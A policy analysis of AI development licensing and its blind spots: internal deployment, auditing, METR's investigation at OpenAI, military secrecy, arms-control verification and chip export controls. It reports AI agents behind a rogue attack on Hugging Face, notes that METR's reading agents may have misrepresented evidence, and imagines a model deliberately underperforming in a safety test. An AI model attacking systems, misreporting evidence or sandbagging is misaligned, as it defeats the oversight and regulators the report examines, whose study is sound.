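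**Unclear scope.** SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to review their risk assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. It could mean the number of users, the length of use or how much the company relies on the results. AIREA defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so its ban on non-compliant deployment would not apply to a model that stays in that custody. The EU AI Act also covers systems that a company puts into service for its "own use". Kwon and Casper think this includes most internal models in operation, but the boundaries are untested.

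Assessments at fixed points can miss changes made between them. Both state laws require a confidential summary of internal risks every quarter and let the company decide which modifications are substantial enough to disclose. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a model in January, then trains it further every day in February and connects it to new tools. By March the model may be far more capable, but the company could call each change minor. The EU's code requires an update when a model's capabilities change materially, and the provider again judges what is material.

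Missing information matters most in a compartmentalised company, because a regulator has no independent way to find out which internal models exist. AIREA would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and weights, but officials can only ask for a model they already know about. The RAISE Act makes large developers register with New York, but registration doesn't reveal which models they use internally. In the EU, detailed model reports are due only when a model goes on the market. For models that stay inside the company, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety procedures. Incident reports, due within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, arrive after something has gone wrong.

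Kwon and Casper also find that neither state law provides a way to check whether the quarterly summaries are accurate, since companies don't have to hand over the underlying test data. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more favourable to SB 53. It describes the law as trusting companies to manage and disclose their risks while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. But it also concludes that California must strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing AI. A state that receives only summaries and has few people qualified to question them can make little use of a power to verify.

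### Auditors on the company's own staff

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI companies set up internal audit departments, which banks and listed companies already have. Such a department checks the company's controls and reports directly to the board, not to the managers it examines. By design, it has unrestricted access to internal information. Its head proposes an audit plan, which the board approves.

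Gomez and colleagues distinguish three levels of audit:

- A model-level audit tests, for instance, whether safety evaluations reflect how a model really behaves. It gives the most direct evidence of danger, but the results go out of date quickly.
- A system-level audit checks the controls around the model, such as access rights, logs and the protection of weights.
- A governance-level audit examines who may approve or stop a project, and whether warnings reach the board.

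The system and governance levels are the most useful against compartmentalisation, because records of access rights or approvals can reveal a project that nobody mentioned. Audit frequency also matters. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so an annual audit could miss three of them. They discuss quarterly and continuous audits as more disruptive alternatives.

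An internal audit department is well suited to a company where no one knows about all of the work. Its staff already have clearance and can build up a list of projects over years, whereas a visiting auditor has to start from the list that management provides. The department is less useful when the company's leaders are the ones hiding work. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that in-house auditors raise more doubts about independence than outside firms do, and they cite earlier work on how hard it is to stay independent in a fast-moving company run by its founders. They suggest a mixed team, in which a chief auditor on the company's staff works with outside specialists who receive different levels of access. An internal audit department also reports to the board, so a licence would have to give the regulator a right to see its findings.

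### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation shows in unusual detail what a frontier developer let outsiders see, although it was not a licence audit. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked on OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits between late July and mid-August 2026. They published their report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own findings, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

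OpenAI set the period the investigation would cover, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed in public, and OpenAI added the seventh. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI had said publicly that related activity began in May and continued after 13 July, so the investigators knew of relevant events that were outside the scope of their investigation.

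Shortly before, METR had set out what a thorough investigation of such an incident would need, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes. The table compares these requirements with what the investigators got.

| What METR said investigators need | What they got at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run all the models involved | One of the two models, but not the one behind about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack |
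| Complete transcripts of the agents' work | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a little over 90 per cent of the relevant activity by METR's estimate |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, since the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |

The investigators checked whether the transcripts were complete. On the first two visits they had only about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out this limitation in a draft, OpenAI invited them back and provided a much broader set. They then drew 100 messages at random from a separate record of the agents' communication and looked for the transcript behind each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages, although some transcripts lacked small parts.

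This does test completeness, because it compares a list with a record that was not derived from it. But both records came from OpenAI, and the investigators had no direct access to its infrastructure data. They also saw only one transcript from before 6 July and relied on OpenAI's assurance that they had missed no critical step in those first days. The investigation's scope also excluded whether the main model, which OpenAI described as a research model not intended for production, might contribute to products indirectly, for instance by generating training data. A regulator enforcing a development licence would need to answer that kind of question.

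The three investigators could not read all 1,300 transcripts in six days because many ran to millions of tokens. They delegated most of the reading to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also played a small part in the incident. The agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes noticed only much later, and METR could not rule out that the agents had misrepresented some of the evidence. More time or a model from another developer would have helped.

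METR took no payment for investigating OpenAI, but accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits from the company, which covered what was probably the largest expense. OpenAI also raised its usual limits on how fast the investigators could use the model. They could hardly have analysed so much material in time otherwise. An auditor who depends on such help can examine only as much as the company is willing to support.

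OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a broad description of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 and removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. METR says the report notes any other removal that was important to its conclusions. METR also admits that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting decisions, though it stands by its findings.

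Commenters on the online forum LessWrong objected to the narrow scope of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* and to OpenAI's control over its text. One refused to call the report independent and asked for the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents. Another replied that OpenAI had twice given the investigators more access after the first visit proved insufficient. OpenAI seems to have cooperated, and METR praises it for that. But METR had no right to enter, stay longer or widen the questions, and a regulator most needs access to companies that would rather not cooperate.

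### Who chooses the auditor

The White House accord will soon put more outside auditors into AI companies. It commits the six signatories to internal controls on their models during training and deployment, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives reports from both. The companies have since agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have the board committees meet by then.

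As the National Law Review points out, the accord is not legally binding and sets no rules on auditors' qualifications, independence or methods. Each company may choose and pay its own auditor, and nobody has to publish the results. The auditor's task is also narrower than a licence would require, because the accord only calls for a check on whether the company's controls work as intended. An auditor could confirm this for every model in the audit without asking whether another model exists. Still, the new auditors could matter if Congress later makes the commitments compulsory, which the accord mentions as a possibility.

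California has gone further on the choice of auditor. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026), SB 813, which the legislature passed in August 2026, requires a state agency to certify independent verification organisations by 1 January 2028. Certification can keep out unqualified or dependent auditors, but it doesn't by itself determine what certified auditors will see. The framework is also meant for testing frontier models before release, so a model the company never releases could escape it.

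Evaluators embedded in a company for months or years would deal with the shortage of time. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators in AI companies. Nuclear regulation offers a precedent. Kwon and Casper note that US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors work at the plants with real-time access to monitoring data. METR's experience also supports the idea, because the investigators corrected and greatly expanded their account on each return visit. An evaluator who is there all year can see a model change between quarterly reports and notice when a team moves to a project that isn't on the list.

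An embedded evaluator with clearance for three projects knows little more than an employee with the same clearance. Evaluators need to see the full register of projects and be able to enter any project without asking its managers. The regulator should also pay the evaluators and move them between companies from time to time, since people who share an office for years may become reluctant to cause trouble for each other.

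Better records would help every kind of auditor. Kwon and Casper discuss requiring companies to log each modification of an internal model and to submit the evaluation data behind their quarterly summaries. They also suggest that legal duties could depend on what a model does, such as whether it performs work the company relies on, so that a company could not avoid them by labelling the model as research. Such a rule would still be hard to enforce, because the regulator would first have to learn how the company uses the model.

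### The security objection

Companies can reasonably object that every outsider with deep access is another person who might leak a secret or lose a laptop. An embedded evaluator with access to every project would be a particularly attractive target for spies, since the company's own rules are meant to stop any one person from knowing so much. Kwon and Casper accept that models and development methods are legitimate trade secrets, and that information held by a regulator could be exposed by a breach or disclosed under a transparency law. Gomez and colleagues find that access to technical information improves an audit but increases the security risk.

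The objection justifies restrictions on how auditors handle information. They can work on the company's premises, on its computers, without taking copies. The options Gomez and colleagues list include tiered access, time limits and "clean rooms" (controlled environments for viewing sensitive material). Arms inspectors have long worked under comparable restrictions, known as managed access. According to Kwon and Casper, banking, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals also have arrangements that let regulators check confidential information without making it public.

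A company can protect its secrets without choosing the scope of the investigation. In METR's case, OpenAI protected its secrets by keeping the work on its premises and editing the published text, while the investigators read the transcripts unredacted. It could have done the same if a regulator had chosen the dates and questions. It could also have edited only the public version, with the regulator receiving the full report.

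Auditing is harder when even the existence of a project is secret. To test whether a declaration is complete, though, an auditor at first needs to know only that the project exists, who leads it, how many chips it uses and roughly what it is for. The company could record these facts in a register, show it to one or two vetted auditors, and withhold the algorithms until something in the register gave them a reason to look further.

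## What changes when the state keeps its own AI work secret?

A law can require a company to show its register of secret projects to a vetted auditor. But when a secret project is the state's own, the agency that runs it usually decides who may know about it. A civilian regulator could therefore license every private laboratory in the country without knowing that the army is training a model.

### How classification differs from company secrecy

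The US government classifies sensitive information at three main levels, which DW lists as confidential, secret and top secret. To read it, a person needs a security clearance for that level and a work-related reason, known as a "need to know".

Leaking a trade secret can also be a crime, but American law protects employees who report a suspected offence to the government in confidence, and a regulator with the necessary legal powers can demand the secret itself. An employee on a classified project who reports the same suspicion to an uncleared AI regulator risks prison. The employee can lawfully report it to people with clearance instead, such as an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee.

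Giving the regulator's staff security clearances would solve only part of the problem. Special access programmes keep their own lists of approved people, so an official with top-secret clearance may not know that a particular programme exists. For the most sensitive programmes, the defence secretary may limit reports to Congress to the senior members of a few committees. Inside a company, the finance department can help an auditor find a missing project, but this works less well with the state because parts of its budget are also classified.

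### Frontier models on classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Their systems will run on networks at Impact Level 6, which covers information up to the secret level, and Impact Level 7, which covers more sensitive material. It is unclear how the department will use them, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

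Anthropic's Claude models were already among the few available in classified settings, and the US military used them during the Iran conflict and in an operation against the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. After a contract dispute, the Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that, as of September, the department expected to finish moving all classified work off Anthropic's models by October and was already introducing frontier models tuned for military use.

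Most of this concerns the use of finished models, which a development licence might not cover. Such a licence would more likely cover training. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* relays a report that officials were discussing military versions of commercial models. An accredited data centre would combine a copy of the model with classified data, such as surveillance reports. Company staff would see the data only in rare cases and with clearance. Officials wanted to try unclassified data first.

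A licence that adds later training to a model's original total would count the compute used on such a copy. But the person who signs the developer's declaration might not be allowed to know how large the training run was, or what the copy could do afterwards. Safety tests of the public model may also be a poor guide to the military one. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found that the military had asked for a tool with "minimal refusal rates". The request shows that the military wanted something different from the public product, though it doesn't prove what OpenAI delivered.

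The Intercept had to sue for the records behind that story and *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). In July, Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) about how little the department tells Congress and the public about its use of these tools.

### What the laws leave out

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to any type of entity, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* confirms that this includes private ones, so a contractor gets the same exemption as a defence ministry. The recital justifies the exclusion partly by the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states.

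The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. A company that sells the same system to hospitals and an army must still follow the Act when supplying the hospitals. But if it builds a system only for the army, the Act doesn't apply, however much compute the system took. The paragraph also refers only to AI systems, whereas the Act's compute threshold applies to general-purpose models, so lawyers could dispute how the exemption applies to a model used to build both civilian and military systems.

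Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that the exclusion fits badly with earlier EU case law and that national security is hard to separate from public security. A system that searches for terrorists in police data could plausibly fall under either. Whoever classifies such a system decides whether the regulator may inspect it, and the regulator can hardly challenge the classification without inspecting the system first.

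The American bills described earlier are written mainly for companies, and their effect on government work depends on their definitions. Coverage under Rep. Lieu's kill switch bill depends partly on sales, so the bill would seem not to cover a model that an agency builds for its own use. Under the MONITOR Act, a contractor's delivery to the Pentagon might count as a release, but a government laboratory that keeps its own model has not released it. The draft SAFE AI Act would do better with contractors because its tests come earlier, provided that a contractor working on a classified project counts as a covered developer.

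The Ban Superintelligence Act looks broadest, since it prohibits development itself. But American courts presume that a law addressed to any "person" does not bind the federal government unless Congress makes that clear. A bill meant to cover the state's own work would need to name federal agencies and their contractors, and specify who would be cleared to inspect them. Leaving them out would have a precedent, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses commercial power stations but not the navy's reactors.

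### The transparency-security tradeoff

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why a state that is respecting a limit, and wants to prove it to its rivals, may still refuse to let them check. Inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons also learn how to attack it. An agreement must reveal enough to expose cheating without giving the inspecting side too large a military advantage, and sometimes no level of access meets both conditions.

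In their model, one state could arm secretly and the other watches. The first state gets a reward for keeping the agreement and loses it if caught. If we ignore the discount on future gains, an agreement without inspectors can work when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret work succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other state detects work that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the agreement saves by avoiding an arms race or war, G is how much more the cheating state gets if it succeeds than if it is punished, and k is the cost of the work. The left side is the most the cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

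With the invented values λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 60 and k = 1, the right side is 5, so τ must be at least 0.44. If spies and satellites would detect the work only 30 per cent of the time, the agreement needs inspectors. But what the inspectors learn may make an attack so attractive that their own government breaks the agreement to launch one. The model assumes that both sides find out at once when secret work succeeds, but a state could keep a trained AI model secret for months, which makes early detection more important.

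Coe and Vaynman find the tradeoff in three historical cases, including Iraq's resistance to inspections after the Gulf War. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections because they might expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it could not otherwise be sure of Germany. The most successful agreement of the period limited only large warships, which spies could count without permission. Likewise, most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor by itself.

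Outsiders can see and count large data centres, as they can battleships, but not what the chips inside are doing. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that inspectors trying only to certify how much compute a site contains might also learn about its security systems. Better sensors don't necessarily help, because information that improves monitoring can also improve espionage, as *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out.

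*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) concludes that a treaty on AI in general would probably fail, but that one on superintelligence could succeed, since developing it would need unusually large data centres and nobody yet depends on it. This reasoning draws on *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), which covers technology with both civilian and military uses. It argues that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell the two uses apart and the technology is not woven into the rest of the armed forces and the economy. States could further limit what inspections expose by keeping the clusters that train superintelligence away from the computers that run military AI.

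That advice has become harder to follow. Since it was published in January 2025, the Pentagon has signed up several leading developers at once, so an inspector who examines their most advanced training may be looking at the next model for a classified network. Chips with built-in verification might allow narrower checks. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that they could show that a military system is configured only for defence. This method would not work on chips that lack the feature.

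### How A Narrow Path could fail in China

ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path*, relies on national regulators that are adequately independent of political decisions and have the power to stop training runs, revoke licences and even dissolve companies. Other countries would have to trust each regulator to use these powers against its own national champions, and China's political system gives them several reasons to doubt that a Chinese regulator would.

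Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party and to ministries that also promote industry, and they tend to enforce AI rules in campaigns that follow political priorities. China has never had a national AI licence of this kind. If it did, a regulator under pressure might begin by accepting a report that understated one training run, then accept a model that deliberately underperformed in its safety test. Eventually a developer could be well past the licence's limit with the regulator's knowledge, even if no senior leader had planned it.

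Local officials have their own motive to protect AI companies, since their careers depend heavily on growth and investment, and a successful AI company brings both. Under the national air pollution plan of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions, disabling monitors and delaying enforcement. This changed only when the central government sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed the local authorities. Officials in Anhui, home of the AI company iFlytek, or in Guizhou, which has attracted many data centres, could be similarly tempted to delay an inspection or help a company with its paperwork. Hiding AI work would be easier than hiding pollution, because smog is visible and drifts into the next province.

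Companies may also deceive a regulator that is trying to do its job. A developer could train several models below the threshold, partly on grey-market chips, and merge them after the audit. Internal oversight committees would do little to stop this where they have no real power over management.

Even if all of this worked, the national government might change its mind. While China depends on foreign chips, it could lose access to them if it broke an agreement. Once it can make enough advanced chips at home, it has less to lose and may think that reaching powerful AI first matters more than keeping the agreement. If either China or the United States then began to support a laboratory outside the rules, the other would probably do the same.

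China's civil nuclear sector is a more realistic model for AI oversight than an independent agency. The China Atomic Energy Authority and the National Nuclear Safety Administration both sit within Party-led ministries, yet they work with inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar AI agreement would require technical competence and outside verification instead of political independence. It could provide local authorities with equipment and training, which would also let the international body see what they were doing. Party committees inside technology companies could also enforce the rules if the leadership wanted them to.

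China is a recognised nuclear-weapon state, so the IAEA inspects only civilian facilities that China has offered for inspection. These inspections can verify what happens at a civilian reactor, but they were never meant to reveal the weapons programme. An AI agreement modelled on this arrangement would leave out military work, as the EU's AI Act does.

### Do the same problems exist in the United States?

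Political control of the regulator changes when the state keeps its own AI work secret. Under three of the bills, the regulator would belong to the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss. The government is also a major customer of the companies it would regulate. A licensing official who wanted to halt a supplier's next model might have to explain the decision to the Pentagon. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described officials and companies preparing safety measures in secret, which lawmakers criticised as "ad-hoc".

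Pressure can come from the government as well as from industry. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its technology for autonomous weapons targeting or domestic surveillance, according to iTnews' *Pentagon pushing AI companies to expand on classified networks*. The supply-chain label that followed the contract dispute barred the Pentagon and its contractors from using the company's models. Other developers may fear similar treatment if they refuse a classified project or tell a civilian regulator too much about one. Anthropic could at least challenge the label in court, and journalists could sue for the contracts, but such protections are far weaker in China.

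Local obstruction is a smaller worry. American states use tax breaks to compete for data centres, so their officials have some reason to be lenient. But federal officials would issue the licences, and so far California, New York and Illinois have regulated AI developers more strictly than the federal government has.

The risk that a country's incentives will change applies at least as much to the United States. It already has the advanced chips that China is still trying to produce in quantity, so it would lose less by leaving an agreement today. An administration that believed China was close to a breakthrough could exempt a government laboratory from the domestic licence and might also classify the exemption.

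### Can a state hide the chips?

The usual reply is that secrecy laws can't hide a data centre. Large AI projects need chips from a few suppliers, a great deal of electricity and a building that satellites can photograph. For these reasons, *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a superintelligence project would be extremely hard to conceal.

Evidence suggests that the largest sites are hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that researchers had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. According to a single study, satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 such chips would be difficult.

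Smaller projects could still matter. At the speed assumed in the four-site example, 10,000 chips perform 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million chips may remain unaccounted for after further tracing, and they can't rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. States can also spend more on concealment than companies can. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars to defeat verification.

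Some of the more unusual hiding places look impractical. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a large underwater site might escape detection once running. But observers would probably notice the ships laying its power cables, and repairing the hardware under water would be very difficult. A mine would be easier to maintain, and the builders could pass off the construction as ordinary mining. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests tracking chips early and banning data centres in bunkers and submarines before anyone builds them.

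It is simpler for a government to use a data centre that everyone knows about. Suppose a declared commercial site has 100,000 chips and the defence ministry reserves 10,000 of them in a locked area. Those chips can do the same work as the hidden site, but the building, its electricity supply and the chips' owner all have an innocent explanation. Tracing a chip to Microsoft or Amazon doesn't reveal which customer is using it. The arrangement need not be deceptive, since cloud companies openly sell computing for classified work.

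A regulator could ask how large the closed area is without asking what happens inside. At the same speed, 3,000 chips can perform at most about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, so a closed area of that size could not complete a run of 10²⁶ operations on its own in that time. Cleared inspectors could count the chips and tell the regulator only whether the number was below the agreed limit. They would have to check every closed area in the country, since several small ones could share a run. The state would therefore have to give them a full list of these areas.

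## How do cross-border operations limit a national licence?

A government can relax its own secrecy rules to let its regulator see more, but it cannot change another country's. When a developer works abroad, some of the evidence is therefore in places the regulator can enter only by invitation.

Under international law, a state may make rules for much conduct abroad, especially by its own companies or where the conduct causes harm at home. But it may not enforce those rules on foreign territory, for example by searching a building, seizing a server or forcing a witness to answer, unless the other state agrees. The Permanent Court of International Justice made this distinction in 1927 in the *Lotus* case, between France and Turkey, over a collision at sea.

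Competition law shows that a state can outlaw conduct abroad without having the power to investigate it there on its own. *AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, describes how American and European authorities first punished only price-fixing agreements made on their own territory. As international cartels grew, they began to punish any agreement that raised prices at home. A cartel that meets in Tokyo can therefore break American law, but the FBI still needs Japan's permission to search the meeting room.

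Congress could require a licence for every large training run by an American company, anywhere in the world. The regulator could fine the company at home for a false declaration. But to find out whether the company's data centre in Malaysia holds 5,000 chips or 10,000, the regulator's inspectors would need Malaysia's consent. Even if the licence obliged the company to open all its sites, Malaysia could turn the inspectors away. Sending a private auditor instead may not solve the problem. Switzerland, for example, punishes people who carry out official acts for a foreign state on Swiss territory without permission, and this may include collecting evidence for a foreign regulator.

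### Who holds the records

Developers mostly go abroad for ordinary commercial reasons, and they keep the records that their business and local law require. The table assumes that the home regulator has a legal right to demand documents from the developer.

| Route abroad | Records the home regulator can demand | What it can't get without foreign help | Who else holds records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Chip purchases, building contracts, electricity bills, job logs on company systems | Entry to the site, a count of the chips | Host country's customs and planning offices, electricity company, chip supplier |
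| Subsidiary | Group accounts, payments between the companies, documents the parent controls | Files that only the subsidiary holds, compulsory interviews with its staff | Local company register and tax office, the subsidiary's bank and auditor |
| Rented compute | Rental contracts, invoices, the developer's own job logs | The provider's logs and customer files | Cloud provider, owner of the data centre, chip supplier |
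| Movement of staff or model weights | Employment records, access logs, records of file transfers | A former employee's later work, copies on foreign servers | New employer, immigration authorities, foreign hosting company |

Electronic records are the easiest to obtain from abroad. An American appeals court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails that it stored in Europe. Congress responded in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires US-based companies to hand over stored data under a warrant or subpoena, wherever the server is. The Act serves law enforcement agencies, so a licensing regulator would need a similar power of its own. It could then read a Malaysian data centre's job logs from Washington. But the developer produces those logs, and someone still has to count the chips on site to check the logs against the hardware.

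Chip suppliers can provide part of the count. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule requiring an export licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies with American headquarters can receive them without a licence if monthly reports go to BIS, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The reports list the buyer and its ultimate parent, the destination, the product, the quantity and the date. A licensing regulator with access to these reports would know roughly how many chips an American developer had taken to Malaysia since the rule began, but not what they were computing.

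Malaysia may soon have matching records. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) notes. If the US and Malaysian governments compared their figures, they could notice a shipment that left the United States and never reached a declared site.

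### Subsidiaries and their parents

A subsidiary is a separate company under local law, so a rule that names only the parent may not apply to it. In the summer of 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parents are on a Pentagon list of firms with likely ties to the Chinese military. According to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026), export control law at the time did not stop such subsidiaries from buying AI services, so a restricted parent could legally get access to them through Singapore.

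Both suppliers' stated policies allow such customers. Google says it permits the use of its services in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that ban customers from distilling its models. OpenAI says it serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its protections. The reported sales don't show that the subsidiaries broke these terms or passed anything to their parent companies.

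Separately, in a letter to a Senate committee, Anthropic accused Alibaba of distilling Claude models through about 25,000 fraudulent accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges. That averages about 1,160 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could also reach. A subsidiary that buys under its own name at least leaves a company register entry that an investigator can trace to the parent.

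A licence that counts a developer's subsidiaries together with the parent needs a test of which companies belong to the group, and the usual test is ownership. Swanson (2025) explains in *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* that in September 2025 BIS extended its trade restrictions to any company at least half owned by firms on certain lists. A firm could own 49 per cent of a company and control it by contract without triggering such a rule, so a licensing law should also take into account who directs the work. Governments can also suspend an ownership rule for diplomatic reasons. BIS suspended this one within about six weeks, until November 2026, after trade negotiations with China.

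### Rented computing power

A developer that rents compute abroad has no foreign building or hardware to declare. American export rules were unclear about such rentals for years. Since October 2023 they had prohibited exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, without saying whether this included chips whose computing power the entity only rented. Chinese companies therefore appeared free to rent chips they could not buy. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell, citing press reports, has said Alibaba and ByteDance trained models on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres.

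The November rule tries to close the gap through the chip supply, in three steps:

1. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries.
2. To show that it didn't know, the supplier has to ask the data centre who its customers are and who owns them.
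3. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the rule presumes that the supplier knew, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

A foreign data centre that wants more chips therefore has to keep customer records and show them to its supplier. BIS can then ask the supplier for information that its own agents could not lawfully seize abroad. The rule also requires a licence when an intermediary rents the chips to train a model for a restricted company, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out. Without that provision, a Chinese company could avoid the licence requirement by ordering a finished model from a Malaysian contractor instead of renting chips itself.

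The set amount equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the speed assumed in the four-site example, these chips would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations a year and take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. Customer checks would therefore begin well below the scale of a frontier training run, at least when the capacity is in one data centre or in sites that BIS treats as linked.

This method could support a national AI licence, but the November rule was not written for that purpose. An American developer that rents the same Malaysian chips for its own work is not a restricted customer, so its name would not trigger the requirement. Congress or the regulator would have to also require reports of large rentals by licensed developers.

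Customer records also contain little information about how the chips are used. The rule exempts computing used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, but a data centre can prove who rented its chips more easily than it can prove that the chips ran only such systems.

The legal basis is also uncertain. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which Congress has not passed. A court could decide that BIS cannot prohibit the rentals without that bill.

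### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud computing company based in Singapore, is an example of a business whose records are spread over several countries. In *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, Shilov summarises the New York Times investigation that made the case widely known in 2025. The newspaper traced Megaspeed to 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company that created an offshore unit in Singapore in 2023. Megaspeed then spent about $2 billion on Nvidia processors and allegedly made them available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China, and Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing.

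The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) sets out the main steps of the American inquiry, which the authorities have confirmed. The Commerce Department opened the case in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, which it could do because Nvidia is an American company. In June its agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officers and interviewed the chief executive, Alice Huang. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. The departments' joint statement of November 2026 announced no charges against Megaspeed.

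Singapore began its own investigation in February 2025. According to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*, the home ministry says it learned of the American interest in Megaspeed only from the June visit. By then, the two governments had been investigating the same company separately for about four months.

The countries involved were also enforcing different laws. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its police could not pursue a breach of the American chip rules as such. Instead, they investigated whether someone had lied in Singapore about where the servers were going. The servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police needed records from both ends of the journey to find out whether the servers had gone further.

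In March 2025, Singapore's law and home affairs minister had described the same difficulty in a related server case. CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports* quotes him as saying, "We have no visibility beyond our borders". In the Megaspeed case, the American server maker Supermicro gave the police only limited cooperation. Singapore asked the American authorities for help in July 2025 and repeatedly from September, and says it has received little. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence that Huang had committed an offence. They gave her a warning for playing down her role in the company, returned her passport and barred her from coming back. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

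Accounts still conflict on where the chips ended up. CBS News' *Singapore held Alice Huang's passport for months* cites an unnamed source who said investigators suspected that "some or all" of the servers had gone on to China. The New York Times reported that the chips stayed in Malaysian data centres, whose operators let Chinese customers use them for a fee. Malaysia's prime minister said there was no indication that anyone had re-exported them.

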